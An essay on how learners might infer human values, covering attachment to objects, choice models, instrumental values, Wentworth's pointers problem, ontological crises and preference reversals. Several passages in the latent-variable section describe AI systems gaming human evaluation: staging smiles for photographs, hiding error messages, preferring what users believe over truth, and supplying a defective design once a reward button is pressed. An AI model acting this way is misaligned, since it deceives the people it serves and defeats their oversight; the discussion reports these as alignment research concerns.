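The argument is most persuasive about people. Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) opposes the view that our reasons for loving someone are that person's qualities. On that view, if Elena loves Marco for his wit and kindness, she has the same reason to love anyone equally witty and kind, and a better reason to love someone wittier. Her love should also lapse if an illness makes him dull. Most people find these conclusions wrong. Kolodny argues that Elena's reason for loving Marco is her relationship with him, which includes a history that no double of him shares with her. In *Irreplaceability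 and Unique Value* (2004), Christopher Grau likewise argues that something can be irreplaceable because of its history, even if none of its qualities are unique.

A learner's task is to find out what Elena values, and that includes attachments that began as convenient habits. A sceptic can say that attachment to a particular person is a habit suited to a world without duplicates. Nobody else has exactly Marco's qualities, so someone who keeps track of Marco will behave the same way as someone who keeps track of his qualities, and keeping track of Marco is simpler. Such attachments may well have arisen this way, but Elena still values them.

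### The original as one more attribute

Defenders of the attribute view can reply that being the original is itself an attribute, though a historical one. A copy of the Queen's goblet with the same shape and metal still lacks the attribute "once belonged to the Queen", so it is not a perfect copy in Lancaster's sense.

The reply is right that many historical attributes apply to more than one object and that people respond to them in a regular way. In *How much are Harry Potter's glasses worth?*, Gelman, Frazier and colleagues (2015) asked children to price the possessions of celebrities, original creations such as the first teddy bear, personal possessions such as a grandfather's baseball glove, and things that were merely old. Sorting objects this way already treats their past as a list of attributes.

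In the experiments in *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects*, one such attribute, a famous owner, affected how children valued a range of objects. Sixty-seven children aged five to eleven valued objects such as Iron Man's mask and a neighbour's mask. A heroic owner raised the value of both attractive things and unattractive ones, such as Harry Potter's broken glasses. Heroes' possessions made of cheap material were valued as highly as similar things made of expensive material that belonged to nobody famous. A villainous owner lowered the value of attractive things, although an earlier study of five- to eight-year-olds had found that villains' possessions were valued more than ordinary ones. A model with a weight on "belonged to a hero" could therefore predict how children would value a hero's umbrella that none of them had seen. Adults respond similarly.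 The paper cites a finding that London homes gained 27 percent more value than neighbouring homes after a plaque announced that a celebrity had once lived there.

Mattos's account of the ballpoint also supports the reply. The pen matters because its owner took the event for a declaration of love. If the message had been hateful, the pen would have had an equally unique past but no special value. Every fork in the kitchen also has a unique past, but people don't value forks for that. So even when only one object has the relevant past, general facts about that past explain why it matters. Kolodny and Grau, who deny that present qualities are the whole explanation, also appeal to history.

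The reply fails if it treats a historical attribute as something to accumulate. Suppose Ana values her green mug because her father gave it to her, and he offers her two new mugs in exchange for it. She would then have two gifts from her father instead of one. If what she values is the attribute, she should accept unless the new mugs are worse in some other way, even if the second gift adds less than the first. But she may well refuse. An attribute so narrow that only her mug has it would fit her refusal but predict nothing about other mugs. Cohen's distinction explains her refusal better, because valuing a particular thing gives her a reason to keep it, but not necessarily a reason to want more things like it.

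A learner that sees only an object's present qualities will make wrong predictions, whichever side is right about the word "attribute". Suppose a child picks her worn rabbit over a new copy 80 percent of the time, and the learner sees only photographs. Wear is the one visible difference, so the logit rule gives it a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. The learner then predicts that she will choose worn toys over new ones in a shop, but Gelman and Davidson found the opposite for toys that children were not attached to. If the learner also had the rabbit's history as an input, it could give wear a negative weight and still predict that she will keep the rabbit.

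To have that history, the learner must keep track of which object is which. Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014), in *Tracking the Actions and Possessions of Agents*, tested whether three-year-olds do this. An experimenter showed a child three novel objects, said of one "This is yours", and scrambled them on a tray while the child watched. In half the sets the three objects were indistinguishable, so a child had to follow the object to do better than guessing, which is right on 2 trials in 6. Across all the sets, children who had been told "This is yours" averaged 4.5 correct trials in 6, compared with 2.8 for children who had instead heard one object given a made-up name, such as "sarn". Both groups beat chance even on the indistinguishable sets. The children kept better track of an object when the label applied to it alone, as "yours" does, than when the label was a name, which usually applies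 to a whole kind.

### Tastes for products

Economists have their own way to represent value that the listed attributes leave out, which is to give each person a separate liking for each product. Berry and Pakes (2007), in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, examine what this addition does. In simplified notation, the utility of product $j$ to person $i$ is

$$u_{ij} = w_i \cdot z_j + \sigma\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

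Here $z_j$ lists the product's attributes, including its price, and $w_i$ lists the weights this person puts on them. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random number drawn independently for every pair of person and product, and $\sigma$ scales it. At $\sigma = 1$ this is the model with "tastes for products", which most applied work uses. At $\sigma = 0$ only attributes matter, and Berry and Pakes call this the pure characteristics model.

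$\varepsilon$ can be read as the weight a person puts on an attribute that only one product has, "being this product". Each person draws a separate weight for each product, and every new product adds an attribute. Berry and Pakes note that a pure characteristics model with as many unobserved attributes as products contains the model with $\varepsilon$ as a special case. This is the economists' version of the reply that being the original is one more attribute.

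If $\varepsilon$ follows a type-1 extreme value distribution, a person with given weights again follows the logit rule, with $1/\sigma$ in place of $\beta$. While $\beta$ represented how rational the chooser is, $1/\sigma$ measures how little people care about products apart from their attributes. One researcher can therefore count a choice as a mistake while another, using the same formula, counts it as evidence of taste.

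### Red buses, blue buses and a hundred mugs

The problem of the pony and the two bicycles is better known in a version about buses. Half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which nobody cares about. The shares should be 50 percent for driving and 25 percent for each bus, but the plain logit model again predicts one third each, which implies that a third of the drivers would switch to a bus.

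The cause is a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the logit rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{car})}{P(\text{red bus})} = \exp(u_{\text{car}} - u_{\text{red bus}})$$

and no other option appears on the right-hand side. The ratio was one to one before the blue bus arrived, so it must be one to one afterwards. In terms of tastes, the model gives every commuter a fresh, independent liking for the blue bus, and some drivers happen to draw a high one.

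Letting people's weights differ helps only if the differences are large compared with $\sigma$. Suppose riding a bus instead of driving is worth +1 to half the commuters and −1 to the other half. The percentages after the blue bus arrives are then:

| $\sigma$ | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1 | 37 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 49 | 26 | 26 |
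| 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The last row assumes that people who like buses pick between two identical ones at random. If the fares differed, they would soon stop choosing at random. If the red bus became cheaper by an amount worth 0.1, then at $\sigma = 0$ every bus rider would take it, but at $\sigma = 1$ only 52 percent would.

Berry and Pakes show how large this error can become. They simulated a market with about a hundred products in each of three years, in which buyers cared only about attributes, and then fitted both models to the simulated data. For one of the cheapest products, a 1 percent price rise actually cut sales by 63 percent. The pure characteristics model gave an estimate of 59 percent, and the model with tastes for products, with $\sigma$ estimated from the data, gave 5 percent. The true value of $1/\sigma$ was infinite, but the estimate was 0.9 with a standard error of 6.7,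 so the sales data contained almost no information about how much people cared about products apart from their attributes.

Tastes for products also make copies valuable. A person who faces $n$ identical options with independent draws of $\varepsilon$ takes the one with the highest draw. The chance that a single draw is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, and the chance that all $n$ are below $x$ is

$$\left[\exp(-e^{-x})\right]^n = \exp(-n e^{-x}) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x - \ln n)}\right)$$

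This is the original distribution moved up by $\ln n$, so at $\sigma = 1$ the person's expected utility rises by $\ln n$. The mug buyers in the previous section put a weight of −0.1 on each dollar. For each of them, a shelf with a hundred identical \$10 mugs would be better than a shelf with one by $\ln 100 = 4.6$ units of utility, which is worth \$46. The gain grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the pure characteristics model the gain is zero, which is surely right if the mugs are identical.

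The damage may be smaller in practice. In the same simulation, Berry and Pakes calculated how much buyers gained over the three years as products multiplied, improved and became cheaper. The true gain was \$266 per person, and the model with tastes for products estimated \$259. Fitting that model to the observed sales lowered its estimate of every product's basic quality, which offset the spurious value of variety. A model can therefore get the total benefit about right and still be badly wrong about what people would accept as a substitute.

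### Three things in one error term

The mugs on the shelf show why $\varepsilon$ is a poor representation of attachment. Nobody in the shop is attached to any of them yet. Sales data record choices that people make before they own the thing, so the feelings that grow up around a mug or a blanket over the years hardly appear in them. Economists also define a product as a type, and someone with a strong taste for one model of mug will take any mug of that model. In a log like Ana's, $\varepsilon$ can stand for three different things:

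- A lasting attachment to a particular will be there tomorrow but does not transfer to a copy.
- A taste for a product type will also be there tomorrow, and it transfers to a copy in full.
- Noise, such as a passing mood or a slip of the hand, is different the next morning.

A hundred identical mugs could be better for Ana than one only if the noise in her choices reflects a real, separate whim about each mug. If the noise consists of mistakes, the extra mugs are worth nothing to her.

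Repeated choices by the same person help distinguish lasting tastes from noise. If 88 of 100 shoppers choose a green mug once, the shoppers may have firm tastes or may all be choosing partly at random. But if Ana chooses her green mug on 88 of 100 mornings, she has a lasting tendency to choose it. An analyst can represent this tendency with an object-specific constant, which gives an option value beyond what its listed attributes explain. If the model lists no attributes, the constant for Ana's mug would be about 2.

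That constant still mixes attachment with taste for the type. A choice between the original and an exact copy would separate them. If the constant is all taste for the type, Ana will not care which she gets. If it is all attachment, she will choose the original 88 percent of the time, and if it is half of each, 73 percent. Hood and Bloom offered children this kind of choice with their cabinet, but an ordinary household log almost never contains one.

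## The case that people value purposes and hidden states

In an example from David Hume, a man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. Philosophers say that he values exercise instrumentally, as a means to something else, and values freedom from pain finally, for its own sake. On this view, an object and its visible attributes matter mostly as means to something else. If Ana likes her ceramic mug only because it keeps coffee hot, she would give it up for a good thermos.

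### From one value to another

De Font-Reaulx uses this structure to answer his value generalization problem, the difficulty that people care about far more outcomes than they ever choose between. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health. He proposes that a learner should reason in the same way, and writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

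$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how good or bad the person finds $o$ in itself, and the $x_i$ are the other outcomes that $o$ affects in the person's own model of the world. Impact compares what the person expects with $o$ and without it:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)\big]$$

The probabilities are the person's own estimates. Collecting terms gives $(V(x) - V(\neg x)) \times (P(x|o) - P(x|\neg o))$, which is how much $x$ matters multiplied by how much $o$ changes the probability of $x$.

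His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, not having it 0, and the vaccination itself −2 because of the sore arm. She believes the vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 10 percent to 4 percent. The impact is $-100 \times (0.04 - 0.10) = 6$, so being vaccinated is worth $6 - 2 = 4$ to her, and she makes the appointment.

A learner that records only "likes being vaccinated: 4" will do badly outside that one case. The table applies the formula to other options, using Miriam's beliefs about the risks.

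| Option | Flu risk without it | Flu risk with it | $r$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, ordinary winter | 10% | 4% | −2 | 4 |
| Vaccine that fits this year's strain badly | 10% | 9% | −2 | −1 |
| Second dose a week after the first | 4% | 4% | −2 | −2 |
| Nasal spray | 10% | 5% | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Sharing an office with a sick colleague, once vaccinated | 4% | 14% | 0 | −10 |

The record alone gives a value of 4 for each of the first three rows and no value for the last two. Given how much Miriam dislikes flu, a learner can fill in every row from her beliefs and the cost of each option, including rows where she has never made a choice. De Font-Reaulx argues that the same reasoning extends to unprecedented catastrophes, because they would destroy things we already know people value.

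De Font-Reaulx says that the probabilities in the formula should describe what would happen if someone intervened to bring $o$ about. Ordinary conditional probabilities could make the vaccine look harmful if clinics invite people with weak lungs first, because being vaccinated would then be evidence of weak lungs. The effects on the list also must not overlap. If flu is bad for Miriam partly because she misses a week's work, adding "misses a week's work" to the list counts that loss twice.

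He blames the neglect of this structure on utility functions, which can rank being vaccinated and being free of flu but cannot represent that Miriam wants to be vaccinated in order to avoid flu. He expects inverse reinforcement learning to put the reward on vaccination itself. This criticism is fairest against reward models that score options directly. An inverse reinforcement learner with "flu" among its states and a model of the risks can put the reward on being free of flu and derive the value of vaccination by planning. Still, Miriam's appointment is consistent with a reward on either one, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour also only partly determines a person's model of the world. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) recommends defining rewards over abstract states and the relations between them, because human goals such as satisfying hunger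 are coarse and made up of sub-goals.

A person's false beliefs can make the inference wrong. Suppose the learner has worked out that the vaccine's impact is worth 6 to Miriam. If she correctly thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by 6 percentage points, flu is worth −100 to her. If she wrongly thinks it lowers her risk by 60 points, flu is worth only −10. A learner that used the medical figure instead of her false belief would overstate her dislike of flu tenfold and advise her badly about everything else that affects her risk.

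The scorpion is also an easy case, since almost everyone values health. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex, but his formula simplifies only the instrumental ones. He lists Liverpool scoring and the survival of the tiger among the things people care about. If a person values these for their own sake, we can't infer that from the fact that the person values health.

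### The real state and the estimate of it

Many purposes concern things that a person cannot observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth models a person as choosing the action $a$ that maximizes

$$E[u(X) \mid do(A = a)]$$

where $X$ stands for all the variables in the person's model of the world. Most of these are latent variables, which the person infers and never observes directly. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, and may never find out.

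People want others to be happy, and would not settle for others only seeming happy to them, so they value other people's actual happiness rather than their own estimate of it. This is hard to reconcile with a second fact about such values, which is that they are not about complete physical descriptions of the world, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

Suppose Omar is choosing a nursing home for his mother. He assigns a utility of 10 to her being happy and 0 to her being unhappy. He sees only a weekly photograph of her, and he believes there is a 90 percent chance that she is happy if she is smiling in it and a 20 percent chance if she is not. A smiling photograph therefore has an expected utility of 9 and an unsmiling one 2. A man who cared only about photographs, and valued them at 9 and 2, would choose exactly the same homes. This holds generally, because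 averaging $u$ over the latent variables gives a utility function of observations and actions alone that produces the same behaviour.

The difference matters once an assistant can interfere with the photographs. Suppose Omar's mother has a 20 percent chance of being happy in a home, and the assistant pays the staff there to make her smile for the camera. The second function assigns the photograph a value of 9, but Omar's real expected utility is 2.

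In a grimmer example from Wentworth, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses genocides that the pictures do not show, so the AI may learn that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve this, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action. The person may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

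*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves that when evaluators see only part of what a system did, the usual training on human comparisons learns a reward that measures how good behaviour looks to them. The proof assumes that evaluators form a belief about the rest and compare options by expected value under that belief. In one example, an assistant that is installing software hides the error messages, and the user prefers the result because they take a clean log as a sign of success. When each state of the world always produces the same observation, a system that optimizes this reward and ends up worse than the true optimum must be making people overestimate its performance, giving up actual performance to make a good impression, or both.

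Simplicity does not favour valuing the real state either. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a network trained to predict the reward that a human will give a chatbot. Valuing honesty and valuing "say what the user believes is true" are about equally simple to learn, but the second predicts reward better because it also predicts correctly when the user is mistaken.

One remedy is to improve the estimate. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators simulated outcomes of the AI's advice before they judge it. It reports significantly higher real utility than with immediate feedback, both in simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. This narrows the gap between advice that looks good and advice that is good, but the evaluator still judges what the simulation shows.

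Another approach is to model the evaluator's beliefs, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes. The paper cites an early experiment in which people approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If the learner includes a model of their belief that the hand was grasping the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping.

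The paper also works out when this removes all ambiguity. Suppose Omar cares about happiness and safety, and gives a score of 5 to a photograph that suggests both. Weights of 5 for happiness and 0 for safety fit this score, and so do weights of 2 and 3. If he gives 3 to a photograph that suggests only happiness, the weights must be 3 and 2, and the learner can value a safe but unhappy home without having shown him one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the learner can build the true features of every possible course of events by adding and scaling the features that people believed they saw. This requires a good model of those beliefs, and supplying one is the main difficulty.

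### Concepts that match nothing

A person may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy even if there are no ghosts, which makes it unclear how an assistant should help them. Wentworth points out that an AI that works within the person's model of the world inherits its errors, but the variables the person cares about may not exist in the AI's own, better model. He calls the problem of finding which things in the world, or in another model of it, a person's latent variables correspond to, if any, the pointers problem.

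If someone's only wish about ghosts is that they be happy, and there are no ghosts, then nothing needs to be done. But some people's reasons for being honest and looking after their families may all depend on what their ancestors' ghosts would feel. Such a person might not know how to live without that belief, and might not trust their own first reaction to losing it.

A more practical reply is that a capable AI will understand what people mean by their words, so people can specify a concept by naming it. This works only if the AI's training also makes it act on that understanding. Suppose engineers train an AI to maximize how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may know what the person wants and still supply a design whose defects will show only after the person presses the button.

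The AI might do better to adopt a person's beliefs along with their utility function. The person would not consider a plan good if it relied on beliefs they distrust. If they do trust the AI's model, an AI that started from their beliefs would come to trust it too, so it could still use that model. But human beliefs are often bad. A more defensible version would use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, though those are harder to find.

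This suggests a standard that does not require an exact translation between concepts. An AI might understand depression as a network of interacting symptoms, with no single variable for it. It should not aim to convince people that their depression is gone. But a patient can have good reasons to think that a psychiatrist judges depression more accurately than the patient does, and could trust the AI for similar reasons. The AI would then aim for estimates that track the real state by the patient's own standards, even where they differ from the patient's estimate. It would still need to be prevented from changing people's values to make them easier to satisfy.

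### Replacing a model of the world

The same problem arises when a single agent improves its model of the world, or ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid this problem, but de Blanc rejects that because the agent's builders care about the world outside its sensors.

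He proposes to translate the utility function. If $U$ assigns utilities to the states of the old model, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new model to probabilities over old states, then the utility of a new state is the average of $U$ under those probabilities. A program searches for $\phi$ together with a map in the other direction, adjusting both until each model, translated by the maps, predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

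De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as one would hope.

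The map would have preserved a different goal less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five places and about 0.5 to the middle one. The old utility function did not specify whether the agent wanted to be near the right-hand end or near the middle. The method also returns the best map it finds even when that map is poor, so an agent that stopped believing in ghosts would still score states of the world by whichever ghost states they most resembled. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

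Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain the connection between them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know its value, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
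- Either part alone is enough to determine its value.

Bob can then work out Alice's variable from any variable of his own that fully explains the connection between the two parts. Everything the parts have in common must pass through Bob's variable, including Alice's variable. This guarantee requires that Alice's variable be recoverable from either part alone, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his explanation. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

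The temperature of a well-stirred coffee is close to a natural latent, because any spoonful reveals it. An assistant with very different concepts from Ana's would therefore probably still have an equivalent of "hot coffee". It is less clear whether happiness is close to a natural latent, because one smile does not determine whether someone is happy, though two long stretches of their life might each come close. *What Values May an AI Learn?* similarly predicts that an AI will share our concept of a tree, but suggests that love and laughter may be harder for a mind without the brain circuitry for them.

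### Learning concepts and values together

Even when a person's concepts match the world, they may leave out something important. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she thinks all the buildings are locked, she will go to the fast-food place, and an observer who ignores this belief will conclude that she prefers fast food.

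They therefore infer the reward $R$ together with $\tilde T$, the person's simplified picture of what each action leads to:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

Suppose she makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is openly accessible, and she goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard, and she gets fast food. Suppose also that people pick the place they prefer 90 percent of the time when they think both are open to them. An observer who assumes that she knows about the doors then gives odds of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$ to $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or nine to one, that she prefers fast food. If the observer instead starts out thinking she is equally likely to know or not know about the doors, the probability that she prefers the bakery rises from 10 percent to 83 percent, because someone who did not know would get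 fast food on the last two trips even if she preferred the bakery.

The cost of ignoring the person's picture can be large. Rane and colleagues use an existing bound on the resulting loss in performance:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max \lVert T - \tilde T \rVert_1$$

$T$ describes what actions really lead to, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a mismatch of only 0.1, the bound is 9, while the largest possible total discounted reward is 10. This is the worst case, and a typical loss may be much smaller.

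In their experiment, 100 people watched simulated walkers cross grids with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walkers knew they could pass through light-coloured notches in the obstacles, and others treated every obstacle as solid. Participants judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal it preferred. In the hard case, a walker who preferred pink but did not know about the notches reached the pink goal on only one of three grids. Seventy percent of participants still inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the three other cases. The joint model got the hard case right, while the model that inferred only rewards assigned high confidence to the wrong goal.

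The participants' answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with the reward-only model, but each figure rests on four cases. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can take a gap in someone's knowledge into account, but not how often they think of it unprompted. The joint model had similar help, since its designers had specified which concept might be missing, which a learner outside the laboratory would have to discover for itself. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that AI systems and people must align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values.

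### Where the chain of purposes ends

A learner that knows all of Miriam's beliefs and concepts must still divide the value of 4 she places on being vaccinated between $r$ and impact. The division above gave −2 to $r$ and 6 to impact. Another gives 4 to $r$ and 0 to impact, which would be right if she enjoyed the trip to the clinic and did not mind having flu. Her choice in a winter with a badly matched vaccine would help tell the two apart, because she would stay at home if the first were right and go to the clinic if the second were.

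People can also come to value a means as an end. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may keep running long after losing it. The formula can represent this as a rise in $r(\text{running})$, but it does not predict when the rise will happen. It can also give a positive $r$ to the colour green, or to the mug that Ana's father gave her. So the view that people value purposes allows that they also value some attributes and particular things for their own sake, and the disagreement is over how much they do.

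One can also ask what any purpose is for. In principle the learner should stop at outcomes whose value consists entirely of $r$, but it cannot identify these from a choice. It also cannot safely assume that all purposes serve a single final value. The obvious candidate is pleasure and the absence of pain, which de Font-Reaulx considers empirically implausible as the basis of all human valuation.

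Acting on a higher purpose is also riskier, because there are more ways to serve it, and the learner needs information about more of the person's other values to reject the bad ones. Keeping Miriam indoors all winter might cut her flu risk from 10 percent to zero. That is an impact of 10, compared with 4 for the vaccine, so a learner whose only goal was to prevent flu would choose to keep her indoors. Miriam would hate that, because she also values her friends, her work and her freedom. A learner that had recorded only "likes being vaccinated" would never have suggested it.

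## The case that there is no fixed level

Many psychologists think that people construct many of their preferences on the spot, from whatever the options and the question bring to mind. The three positions so far disagree about what people value, but all assume that a person already has those values when offered a choice. If preferences are constructed, Ana might treat her mug as just another ceramic mug when she chooses one for breakfast, but as her father's gift when a friend offers to buy it. The main evidence comes from experiments that present the same options to people in different ways.

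### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A safe bet gives a 99 percent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 percent chance of losing \$1. A risky bet gives a 33 percent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 percent chance of losing \$2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, \$3.95 and \$3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students 12 pairs like this and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

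Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. Yet in the six pairs that the researchers report in detail, 73 percent of the students asked more for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent never made it. The other six pairs gave almost the same results. Indifference does not explain the reversals, because students rated their preference for the safe bet as equally strong whether or not they later reversed it.

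Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it down too little for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this account. The difference between the two possible losses correlated at 0.82 with how many students chose the safe bet, but had no effect on which bet they priced higher. The ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many priced the risky bet higher, and at −0.03 with how many chose the safe one.

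In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, and 11 still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript in which Lichtenstein presses one student about his answers. He has priced a risky bet at 550 points and a safe one at 400, but has chosen the safe one over the risky one three times. She sells him the risky bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safe one he prefers, and buys that back for 401. He has lost 149 points, and she could repeat the cycle indefinitely. He sees the problem, but insists that he would be happier playing the safe bet and that pricing the risky one at 399 would be wrong.

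The effect has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino patrons in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and tighter controls to remove the effect, but it persisted.

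Loomes and Pogrebna then tested 184 people with an 80 percent chance of £12 and a 25 percent chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each bet was worth to them. Finally, they stated each bet's worth directly, four times per bet. Thirteen people reversed when their choices were compared with the inferred values, 12 of them in the classic direction, while 118 reversed when the stated values were used, all but one in the classic direction. Eighty-five people valued the risky bet at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times.

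### What a reversal does to the models

Loomes and Pogrebna's averages show how an attribute model would cope. Suppose a bet with probability $p$ of winning $x$ pounds is worth

$$V = p^a x^b, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \ln V = a \ln p + b \ln x$$

This is a linear attribute model with weights $a$ and $b$. The values inferred from choices average £6.55 for the risky bet and £8.18 for the safe one, which gives $a = 1.38$ and $b = 0.97$. The stated values average £18.32 and £8.87, which gives $a = 0.51$ and $b = 0.92$. The weight on the prize, $b$, hardly changes, while the weight on probability, $a$, falls by almost two thirds.

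Loomes and Pogrebna also report average stated values for three other bets, so we can check whether the weights carry over to them. These values are in pounds and came from different participants than the choices did.

| Bet | Inferred from choices | Predicted by choice weights | Stated directly | Predicted by stated-value weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of £40 | 7.22 | 6.79 | 15.74 | 16.36 |
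| 70% chance of £15 | 8.64 | 8.45 | 9.76 | 10.18 |
| 80% chance of £40 | 25.12 | 26.29 | 29.02 | 26.99 |

Each pair of weights predicts new bets to within about 7 percent, as long as the question stays the same. But the choice weights imply that a 30 percent chance of £40 is worth £6.79, less than half of what people said it was worth.

A model that gives each bet its own constant does no better, because the difference between the constants changes sign when participants value the same bets instead of choosing between them. Participants took the safe bet in 80 percent of direct choices, which under the logit rule puts its constant 1.4 above the risky bet's. But 85 percent of them stated a higher value for the risky bet, which would put its constant 1.7 above the safe bet's.

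People were also consistent within each task. The values they stated for one risky bet had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the values they stated for another, but only 0.17 with the values inferred from their choices about the same bet. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that the two tasks involve different mental processes, and they decline to call either answer the true preference.

Language models show the same pattern. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a preregistered test of four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their choices and prices disagreed 48 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31 percent at the highest, mostly because they chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Replacing human judges with a language model would therefore not remove the problem.

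### An option that nobody wants

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option to a choice set can increase the share of people who choose the option it most resembles. This is harder to explain with fixed utilities than the red and blue buses, which only showed that the ratio between two options' shares can change. If everyone has a fixed utility for each option and chooses the best, a new option can reduce the share of people who choose an existing one but can't increase it, because an option that was not the best of two cannot be the best of three. This holds whether the utilities come from attributes, attachment to particular objects or random tastes.

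Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reproduced the effect with bets. In one study, 507 people could choose a 73 percent chance of \$197 or a 28 percent chance of \$516. For some of them the researchers added a decoy, a 23 percent chance of \$507, which has a lower chance and a smaller prize than the second bet. The second bet's share rose from 14 to 28 percent. In another study, with 791 people and smaller prizes, a decoy raised the second bet's share from 21 to 37 percent.

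The attraction effect vanished when the researchers showed each probability as the shaded part of a wheel instead of a number. The shares then went from 24 to 26 percent and from 34 to 35 percent. The effect also did not appear in any of 19 studies with more natural options, such as fruit, jelly beans and hotel rooms shown in photographs. In one of these, people tasted grape and cherry drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink cut the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, though that could be due to chance. Frederick and colleagues also tried to replicate five earlier findings of the effect with realistic options, and failed each time. The effect therefore seems real for tables of numbers but is poor evidence about ordinary shopping.

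The same data show a different context effect that doesn't need a decoy. Replacing the number with a wheel raised the riskier bet's share from 14 to 24 percent in the first study and from 21 to 34 percent in the second. Under the logit rule, each change equals 0.66 units of utility. A learner that estimated weights from written specifications could be wrong by a similar amount about people who see the products themselves.

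Some bolder claims about constructed preferences have failed. According to the theory of decision by sampling, people judge how large an amount is by its rank among other amounts that come to mind. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* reports strong evidence that manipulating these ranks does not change which options people choose. However, it also found that people value formally identical gambles differently when one of them calls up a real-life setting.

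### Attributes that people ignore

Economists often estimate the weights people give to attributes from choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose between described options. Some respondents may ignore an attribute, perhaps to save effort. Economists call this attribute non-attendance. Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a case outside such surveys, in which some students priced bets by multiplying the amount to win by the chance of winning and disregarded the amount to lose. But losses strongly affected which bets students chose, so ignoring an attribute in one task does not show that people don't care about it.

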